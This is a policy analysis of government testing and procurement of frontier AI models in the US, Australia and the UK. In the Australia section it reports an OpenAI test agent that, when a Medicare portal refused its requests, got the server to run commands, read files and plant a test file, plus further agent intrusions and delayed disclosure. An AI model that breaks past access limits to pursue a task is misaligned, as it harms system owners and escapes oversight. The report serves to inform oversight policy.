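CAISI has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. It can also test a model without the developer's help if the weights are public, as it did with DeepSeek's.

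Developers also give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. If a tester asks an ordinary model to attack a water company's control system and it refuses, the tester learns only that the safeguard worked that time. A version that refuses less shows what the model could do for someone who had found a jailbreak or stolen the weights. By comparing the two versions, CAISI can assess a model's ability separately from the strength of its safeguards.

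Some tests require secret information, so the agreements also allow testing in classified settings. For example, only someone who knows how a military network is defended can say whether a model's plan for breaking into it would work. CAISI gets this expertise from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it convenes. The taskforce began in November 2024 with members from the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

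Other agencies therefore learn about a model partly by helping to test it. This works well for the experts who take part, but a contracting officer in the same department may never hear what they found. The public often learns nothing about the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about them.

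In May 2026 the commentators Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier proposed building on these agreements. Developers would give CAISI access to any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, and the government would respond through existing channels. According to the James Madison Institute, this would have needed no new law. The following month, the White House issued an order that instead put the NSA at the centre.

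CAISI was in a poor position to take on more. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. Its leadership was also unstable. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and lost the job after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. A director with ties to a developer has a conflict of interest when CAISI tests that developer's models, but he could normally leave those evaluations to colleagues. A rule against any such ties would also exclude many of the people who know how to run the tests.

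### What Executive Order 14409 requires

In May, Trump rejected an earlier draft of the order hours before the planned signing ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. That draft gave the government 90 days with a new model, while the final version allows up to 30. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the change a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

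The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as breaking into a series of mock networks, that testers use to compare models. A model that exceeds a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term further, so outsiders don't know how capable such a model has to be.

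Under the order, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. The phrase follows a clause about setting the threshold. It could mean that the NSA director sets the threshold, applies it to individual models, or does both. The last reading is the most natural, since the order names nobody else to designate a model.

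A developer cannot opt out of this stage. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives developers no right they could enforce in court. A vendor excluded under section 4713 has more protection because it can challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, but it also loses sales, whereas the order attaches no penalty to the label.

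Giving the government access to a model is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to select "trusted partners", which get the model early to secure critical infrastructure.

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

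The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without citing a statute or getting a new law from Congress. But the order preserves agencies' existing powers, and ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used its powers under export-control law to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

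| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the model | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials |
| Subject of the tests | National security risks, including cyber | Advanced cyber capabilities only |
| When the government gets access | Before and after public release | For up to 30 days before trusted partners do |
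| What the developer can refuse | Access | Access, but not the designation |
| Who sees the results | CAISI and participating agencies; the public in some cases | Agencies in the classified process; developers "as appropriate" |

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by July 2, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily.

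Suppose a bank, a power company and a federal agency all use a new model to search the same open-source program, and each finds the same flaw. The volunteers who maintain the program get three reports of it, perhaps buried among dozens of false alarms. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the scanning, confirm that flaws are real, rank them by urgency and help distribute patches. Models like Mythos make this coordination more important because they can find flaws faster than people can repair them.

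In July the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request. It also warned that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems would attract attackers. A list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be especially valuable to them.

The NSA's role is another problem because the agency also breaks into foreign networks, and unpatched flaws help it do that. The order does not require the NSA to report every flaw it finds to the clearinghouse.

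### GPT-5.6, from developer to partners

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest public example of a model passing from its developer through the government to chosen partners. This happened in June and July 2026, before officials had finished the framework for the process. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the sequence of events.

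Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI described its plans and the model's capabilities to the government, and officials asked it to start with a limited release. On June 26 OpenAI gave a small group of partners access and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to give everyone access that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

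It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing the partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with officials, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. If Stratfor is right, officials could probably have kept a company off the list.

The preview for officials and the partner stage both resemble the order's design, but the "green light" does not, because the order has no step at which the government approves a public release. No one has said publicly which agencies tested GPT-5.6 or what they found. The classified benchmark was not due until August 1, so officials may have relied on OpenAI's own results or on CAISI's tests.

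The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI had little choice and that the system is therefore licensing in all but name. Two weeks earlier, Commerce's export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw its best models, and OpenAI could see what might happen to a company that displeased the administration.

The timing and Altman's evident reluctance support this argument, though they do not show that anyone threatened OpenAI. The resulting delay also lasted only 12 days. But a short delay is of little benefit to a company that fears the consequences of refusing. Under a formal licensing system, it would at least receive a decision it could challenge in court.

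### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finished its voluntary AI testing framework and would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner reviewed it for Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

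Nobody has published a list of participants either. The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *View*, but that doesn't mean either company accepted its terms. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 shows that it cooperated before the framework was ready, but not what it agreed to afterwards.

It is also unclear which models the vetting would cover. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that it would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software. That would save work, but a cheap model can still be good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service had warned of such gaps if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or major developers stayed out. A Chinese developer would presumably not volunteer its models, though the NSA could run its benchmark on any weights it published.

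Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests some of the same models. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so his two pieces are not independent support for the view that the system amounts to licensing.

### Can test results affect purchases or exclusions?

Executive Order 14409 contains no rule on whether agencies may use the test results when deciding to buy from a vendor or exclude one. No other public document settles the question, though the framework, which is secret, might.

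The nearest provision directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". For these users, the label may be a reason to obtain a model. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three days later, directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A buyer could test for those qualities, but a score for hacking ability would not measure them.

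A high score for finding security flaws would also be weak evidence for excluding a model, because it does not show that the model endangers the systems it runs on. Such a model can come from a trustworthy vendor, and one that is bad at hacking can still leak everything its users type. The NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests that officials may value the same ability that makes a model dangerous.

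Still, nothing in the order prevents officials from using the results. For example, NSA and CISA officials could raise what they learned when the Federal Acquisition Security Council considers a supplier. The main limit may come from developers. The order lets them give access subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements", so a developer could ask the government to promise to keep the results out of purchasing decisions. It is unknown whether the framework includes such a promise.

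Testing is voluntary, and vendors have less reason to submit a model early if sharing a bad result with government buyers could lose them customers. But it would be odd for agencies to buy a model without looking at the best evidence the government has about it. A sensible compromise would let buyers see results about the reliability of the model they plan to use, and limit scores for hacking ability to security officials.

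So far, testing has played little part in exclusions, as the Anthropic and DeepSeek cases show. It is more clearly connected to buying, through the General Services Administration's partnership with CAISI.

Vendors also seem to see a connection between safety measures and federal contracts. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that in August technology companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing while they worked with the White House on secret safety measures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* concludes that the framework's force will depend on whether Congress ties the review to procurement or export rules. If Congress did so, a developer could still decline the review but might lose its government customers.

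### The case against secrecy, and for it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal by Mingyan Liu, criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. If the benchmark used outdated tools, for example, a model might score below the threshold but perform much better for an attacker with newer tools. Developers and infrastructure operators would not know that the test had understated the model's abilities.

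The NSA also has an interest in designating models generously. It reportedly uses Mythos for offensive operations, and early access to other powerful models would help that work. There is no evidence that this interest has influenced its designations, but because the benchmark is secret, there probably never would be. Tech Policy Press contrasts this arrangement with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and keeps records that courts or independent experts can eventually review.

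The strongest arguments for a secret benchmark are practical. If the NSA published the tasks, developers could train their models to pass or fail them, and the scores would soon be a poor measure of what the models can do. Foreign governments could also learn which attacks the NSA finds difficult to stop. The agency knows more than any civilian body about how attackers break into well-defended networks, and it cannot put that knowledge in a public test.

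Semafor's writer argues that nobody can yet certify that a model is safe, and that officials are not hiding a finished safety test. He says the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a realistic account of what the framework can achieve, but it is less comforting to a hospital or a bank, because the government's head start does not necessarily make anyone else safer.

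De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and proposes keeping only part of the process secret. For decades, the government published technical thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key length, but kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish the level of computing power or automated hacking ability that triggers a review.

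The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can count the bits in an encryption key, but a developer may not know how well its model can hack until someone tests it. A threshold based on computing power would also miss capable models that use less of it. Still, even a rough public threshold would let a developer work out whether to expect a review, which it needs to know when it plans a launch.

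Speed was the other reason for the order's light procedures, since a 90-day review could leave a model out of date before launch. Stratfor argues that limits on releases threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. This is a good reason for a short review, but it doesn't explain why officials can't publish the rules. Developers who know the rules can prepare in advance, which shortens the review.

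Secrecy is hardest to justify for the choice of trusted partners. The order contains no criteria for selecting them, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out, though it effectively gives the government a role in deciding who gets early access. A bank with early access can repair its systems weeks before its competitors, and a security firm can find flaws for its clients first. No rule in the order would stop an administration from giving a new model to its own party's national committee before an election and refusing it to the other party's, a hypothetical case described by the Center for American Progress.

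There is some reason to keep the partners' names secret, since a thief who wanted the model might attack the least protected partner. That reason does not apply to the criteria, because officials could announce that a partner must operate critical infrastructure and meet a certain security standard without revealing who has applied.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

Liu proposes leaving the final decisions with the agencies but bringing in outside assessors. The Pentagon would choose them from the federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit organisations that do long-term technical work for the government. She names MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already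 have secure facilities and suitable staff.

The process would resemble FedRAMP's process for cloud services. The centres don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Liu admits that another stage would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

She proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA first.

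The second proposal is easier to adopt because it requires no classified information and would not delay any particular model. The first would probably catch technical mistakes, but it offers less protection against political pressure. The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon, which would select them and already employs them under contract. The Pentagon is also in litigation with Anthropic, one of the developers whose models the centres would assess. An assessor that depends on the Pentagon for most of its income may hesitate to contradict it. Having NIST or Congress choose the assessors would reduce this problem.

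### New coordinators since September 2026

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), it contains voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. The accord mainly changes testing by bringing in assessors from outside government.

OpenAI cited the accord in November when it named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get what OpenAI calls "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The NSA's benchmark measures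 hacking ability and is not designed for such questions. OpenAI chose these assessors itself, whereas under Liu's proposal the government would choose them.

On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published on October 16 for organisations whose AI agents might act outside their instructions during training or testing. They include limiting what an agent can reach, preparing ways to shut it down quickly and using independent external auditors.

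Trump then put a new body, the "Super Intelligence Force", above the agencies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on October 4 that Clayton would lead it. The force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it will review how companies and agencies report breaches and hacks, and recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that it will consider whether AI developers should be legally required to report such incidents to the government. The force's reported charter gives it no power of its own to test a model or exclude a vendor.

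Its members do have such powers in their other jobs. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton can sign exclusion orders for the intelligence agencies. A joint body gives officials a place to ask why the Pentagon excludes Anthropic when the NSA reportedly uses its model. But the two officials most responsible for that exclusion, Emil Michael, who is one of three vice chairs, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who is a member, will also help write the government's recommendations on AI. Anthropic has reason to find that worrying. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects more broadly that the task force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

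PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on November 8, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring CAISI more influence and money, which it needs. In November it still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

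CAISI had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its 2025 report on DeepSeek had let outsiders compare the government's claims with measured results. It also helped agencies that had taken no part in the tests. A buyer at a small agency, for example, could read how often a model followed instructions hidden in an email. That buyer now has to ask CAISI directly or rely on the vendor's figures.

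## Australia: a banned app and a breach by a vendor's agent

Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government systems on February 4, 2025, almost eighteen months before the Department of Homeland Security signed its order for American civilian agencies. In September 2026 the government learned that an AI agent run by OpenAI had broken into a Medicare website, part of the country's public health insurance scheme. The government has not announced a ban on OpenAI's products.

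### The DeepSeek direction

Stephanie Foster, the senior civil servant at the Department of Home Affairs, issued the DeepSeek ban under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the security rules that federal departments must follow. Her order, PSPF Direction 001-2025, required departments to find and remove every DeepSeek product, application and web service on government systems and devices, and to stop staff from installing or using them again. It did not apply to state governments, publicly owned corporations such as Australia Post, or private phones.

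Foster explained in one sentence that, after considering a "threat and risk analysis", she had concluded that DeepSeek posed an "unacceptable level of security risk" to the government. Home Affairs did not publish the analysis. The minister, Tony Burke, said that security agencies had identified a national security risk and that the decision did not depend on the company's country of origin.

The ban came eight days after DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in the American download charts. Like the American agencies that had just blocked DeepSeek on their own networks, Foster did not need an interagency recommendation or have to notify the supplier. Her order, however, bound every department. This procedure is quick, but it leaves people outside the government unable to check her reasoning. For example, it is unclear whether she considered downloaded weights separately from the app, though the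 term "products" is broad enough to cover both.

The ban was still defensible even though no one had yet tested the models properly. Few officials can have depended on an app that new, so removing it caused little disruption, and the American government did not publish its evaluation of DeepSeek until eight months later.

Other governments restricted DeepSeek in the same fortnight. On January 30, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data after it failed to answer the authority's questions satisfactorily. The next day, Taiwan's digital ministry told public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, because data would cross borders and might leak. South Korea's government urged caution on February 4 about generative AI in general, including ChatGPT. Over the next two days, its trade, foreign and defence ministries blocked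 DeepSeek on work computers, each deciding separately. South Korea's privacy regulator then got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app from mid-February until late April. The regulator found that the company had sent users' prompts to a Chinese cloud provider without the users' consent.

The officials issued no joint assessment with these decisions. They used different powers and asked somewhat different questions, since a privacy regulator protects citizens' data and Foster was protecting the government's. Intelligence partners may have shared their assessments privately, but the app's sudden popularity is enough to explain the similar dates.

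### What OpenAI's agent did

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had it research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then turned to a portal where researchers look up aggregate Medicare statistics, run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23.

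When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the information the agent accessed consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

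Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications "minor", which is fair as a description of the data. The method was more worrying, because anyone who could run commands on the server could have tried to do much more than read statistics. Services Australia had not noticed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

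The known extent of the activity also grew. When the government announced the breach, Marles said that the agent's dealings with three other public bodies, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal", but the tabled documents describe an unsuccessful attempt to get non-public data from the institute. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public.

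### How the news travelled

Some accounts date the intrusion to June 18 and others to June 19. Both dates are correct because it happened early on June 19 in Canberra, when it was still June 18 in California.

| Australian date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal |
| August 11–12 | OpenAI's security team finds and records the incident |
| September 1 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Marles; the breach does not come up |
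| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cyber team finds the email in its daily check |
| September 14 | The team starts validating the report and warns technology executives |
| September 15 | The team confirms the vulnerability, and Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
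| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| September 24 | Albanese announces the breach |

The public therefore learned of the intrusion about 14 weeks after it happened. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice what its agent had done and another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. The government accounted for the last two weeks of the delay. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives August 11 as the date of discovery and September 15 as the day the Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, learned of it.

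The September 1 meeting is the most awkward part of the episode for OpenAI. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, says that nobody raised the breach there. OpenAI's security team had known about it for three weeks, though this does not show that Altman knew.

Albanese blamed the company for the delay and for using a public mailbox. Both complaints are justified, but his government also passed the news on slowly. Services Australia took a day and a half to read the email and several more days to confirm it. The officials who coordinate the response to cyber incidents learned of the breach about four days after the Signals Directorate did. Meanwhile, according to the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

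### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI told reporters it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, and it found the breach during that review.

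Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing on October 6 and apologized at the start. "We should have handled our responsibilities better", he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Altman had declined to appear. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff had considered the breach a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

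That explains the choice of inbox better than it explains the 30-day delay. A security team can report a hole in a server before it fully understands how its agent found it, and until Services Australia knew about the hole, others could have used it too. Kwon accepted this. He said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even with partial information, and that it monitored models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. The week before the hearing, he said, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That notice was much faster, but the hack suggests that the new precautions had not stopped the intrusions.

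OpenAI also promised an Australian task force on the risks of more capable AI. By then it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable case involving an Australian government site.

### What the government did about OpenAI

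The government first opened a forensic investigation of the server with help from the Signals Directorate, and the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer and better protected platform. The government also commissioned a "rapid review", run by the Prime Minister's department with several agencies, including Services Australia, which had failed to detect the incident.

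On November 10, Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. The full report remains secret, and he suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore can't read the analysis behind the DeepSeek ban or the findings on OpenAI.

News reports that day differed about whether AI companies now had to report such incidents. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that the government would make immediate reporting mandatory. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

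Ministers announced firmer plans alongside the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute. Officials will also study a criminal offence for developers whose models cause harm that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent. The government expects to put its national AI standards to parliament in 2027. Until then, OpenAI's promise to report incidents promptly is voluntary.

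None of these measures applies to OpenAI as a government supplier. Between September and November, the government announced no suspension of OpenAI's products, no cancelled agreement and no PSPF direction like the one against DeepSeek. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the company was not expected to face any consequences for the hack. In their reported statements, ministers did not say which agencies have contracts with OpenAI or whether anyone had reviewed those contracts.

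In early advice sent to Albanese on October 12, Parliament's committee on AI recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. That would resemble the American arrangements for testing before release, except that a developer that refused could not train its new models in Australia. The reported advice does not mention OpenAI's government contracts.

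In September Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken". The Australian Federal Police told the committee in November that it had not opened an investigation because it had received no formal report of a crime. The government, as the victim, could have made a report itself. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but no court or published finding supports that.

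### Why bar one and not the other

Australia barred DeepSeek from federal systems because of a risk, but let OpenAI keep its access after an actual breach. The two decisions are consistent if a ban is meant to protect the government from a product rather than to punish bad behaviour. Removing DeepSeek's app stops officials' prompts from going to China. The Medicare portal was not using an OpenAI product, and the agent reached it over the open internet from a test on the other side of the Pacific, so removing ChatGPT from officials' computers would not have kept it out.

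This answers much of the charge of inconsistency, but not all of it. A department that gives a vendor sensitive files relies on the vendor to notice and report problems. OpenAI had just taken 30 days to report an intrusion it knew about. That delay is directly relevant to whether to buy from OpenAI, even if the intrusion itself is not.

**Ownership and jurisdiction.** Burke's assurance that country of origin did not matter is hard to reconcile with Australia's other bans. The government had barred TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, from its devices in 2023, and it barred Russia's Kaspersky later in February 2025. Worry about Chinese access to data also lay behind the American orders, and it is likewise a weaker argument against downloaded models. American authorities can demand records from OpenAI too, so the argument depends on which government Australia trusts. Even so, jurisdiction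 explains the DeepSeek ban better than anything else on the public record.

OpenAI did not mean to break into the portal, and the government has not claimed otherwise. The Signals Directorate's annual threat report, published in October, makes a similar distinction. It names hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea, and mentions the "unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" as a separate, newer threat, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. Lack of intent is a good reason not to prosecute, but it is weak grounds for continuing to buy without new conditions, because an unintended intrusion that OpenAI did not notice for nearly eight weeks shows that the company could not control its agent. Foster had published no evidence that DeepSeek intended any harm either.

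DeepSeek's app was new, free and easy to replace. OpenAI's technology is harder to separate from the government's other software, partly because Australian agencies have used Microsoft's Copilot assistant since a trial in 2024, and Copilot runs largely on OpenAI's models. A ban on OpenAI would have had to cover Copilot or exempt it.

The government is also encouraging companies like OpenAI to train models in Australia, which it believes would give it "access and influence". In October, officials had to take down and patch several government websites after researchers found flaws in a widely used programming language, apparently with the help of an OpenAI model. Ministers who hope to use such models for defence have a reason to stay on good terms with their makers.

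But that need is easy to exaggerate. A mandatory PSPF advisory in 2026 told agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", as quoted in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also sent executives to the October hearing, so Australia could have limited its dealings with OpenAI without giving up frontier AI. Dependence explains the government's caution about a total ban, but not why ministers announced no lesser step, such as a pause on new contracts until the review was finished.

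Australia's alliance with the United States may help explain why it did not bar OpenAI, though no official has publicly given this as a reason. Australia relies on the United States for its defence and shares intelligence with it. Barring a leading American company would have risked a quarrel with Washington, which had already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). However, the government went ahead with that ban and now proposes heavy penalties that would fall mainly on American AI companies, which suggests it is willing to risk such quarrels.

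Alliance and jurisdiction are also nearly impossible to tell apart here, because the barred company is Chinese and the spared one is American. A similar breach by a Chinese developer's agent would be a much better test. If Home Affairs then issued a direction within days, it would be hard to argue that intent or the limited damage decided OpenAI's case.

Home Affairs could have used the PSPF to make agencies write a reporting deadline into their contracts with AI vendors, without imposing a ban or waiting for legislation. The American clause discussed earlier sets a 72-hour deadline, but it covers only incidents involving the model the government has bought, so it would not have applied to the Medicare breach. An Australian version would have to cover a vendor's other models, including unreleased ones.

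## The United Kingdom and the European Union: testing, buying and debarment

A British minister who wants to keep a supplier out of public contracts must first investigate it, hear its reply and give it time to go to court. In Australia, by contrast, one senior civil servant barred DeepSeek from every federal department with a single direction. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, runs the British investigations when they concern national security. In July 2026 the government announced that the Cabinet Office would also take over the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, and the job of expanding the civil service's use of AI.

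The European Union's main power over frontier vendors belongs to the European Commission's AI Office, a market regulator that can restrict a model for every customer in Europe. National governments still decide which models to buy.

### Exclusion and debarment in Britain

The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 24, 2025, lets public bodies exclude a supplier from a single procurement or terminate its contract. It also lets a minister debar the supplier by putting it on a public list that affects future contracts. National security is one of several possible grounds.

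A local council needs a minister's agreement before it excludes a supplier as a security threat. Government departments don't need this agreement, but they must consult the National Security Unit for Procurement (NSUP), a Cabinet Office team that works with the intelligence agencies, according to the Cabinet Office's *The National Security Unit for Procurement*. The Ministry of Defence could therefore exclude an AI vendor from one of its contracts without the Cabinet Office's permission, much as an American agency head can.

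Debarment takes longer. Anyone can refer a supplier to NSUP. According to the Cabinet Office's *National Security Debarment Protocol Summary* (2026), NSUP then considers whether a foreign state controls the supplier or could compel it to help with interference, whether the product gives an attacker a technical way in, and how close the supplier would get to sensitive sites, systems or data. It may also consider whether the government could deal with the threat in another way. If the minister opens a formal investigation, NSUP notifies the supplier and explains as much of the concern as national security allows. The supplier can ask for a meeting, submit evidence and offer remedies, such as a change in its internal governance.

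The minister then has to decide whether the supplier, or someone connected to it, poses a threat to national security, whether the circumstances behind the threat are continuing or likely to recur, and, if so, whether to put the supplier on the list. The minister may find a threat and still decide against listing, for example because it would harm diplomatic relations or the economy.

Other ministers can write in with their views, but the Cabinet Office treats the decision as "quasi-judicial" and excludes political considerations. These will be hard to exclude if the supplier is a large American company, because a quarrel with Washington would do both diplomatic and political damage.

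Before deciding, the minister normally sends the supplier a draft report, or relevant parts of it, and allows at least ten working days for a response. After deciding to debar a supplier, the minister must wait eight working days before adding it to the debarment list. If the supplier applies to a court for interim relief in that time, the minister cannot list it until the court has dealt with the application. The supplier can also appeal. According to guidance from the Welsh Government (2025), a court may hear sensitive evidence without the supplier present, though probably only in rare cases such as national security debarments.

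Anthropic could reply to the Pentagon's claims only after Hegseth had excluded it. Under the British procedure, it would probably have seen those claims and could have answered them before the minister decided.

A British minister can also debar a supplier more narrowly. A mandatory national security entry applies only to contracts of a particular description, such as technology for sensitive government sites. A discretionary entry lets each public body decide whether to exclude the supplier. A minister who feared that a model might refuse orders in combat could bar its maker from contracts for battlefield systems while leaving the tax authority free to use the model.

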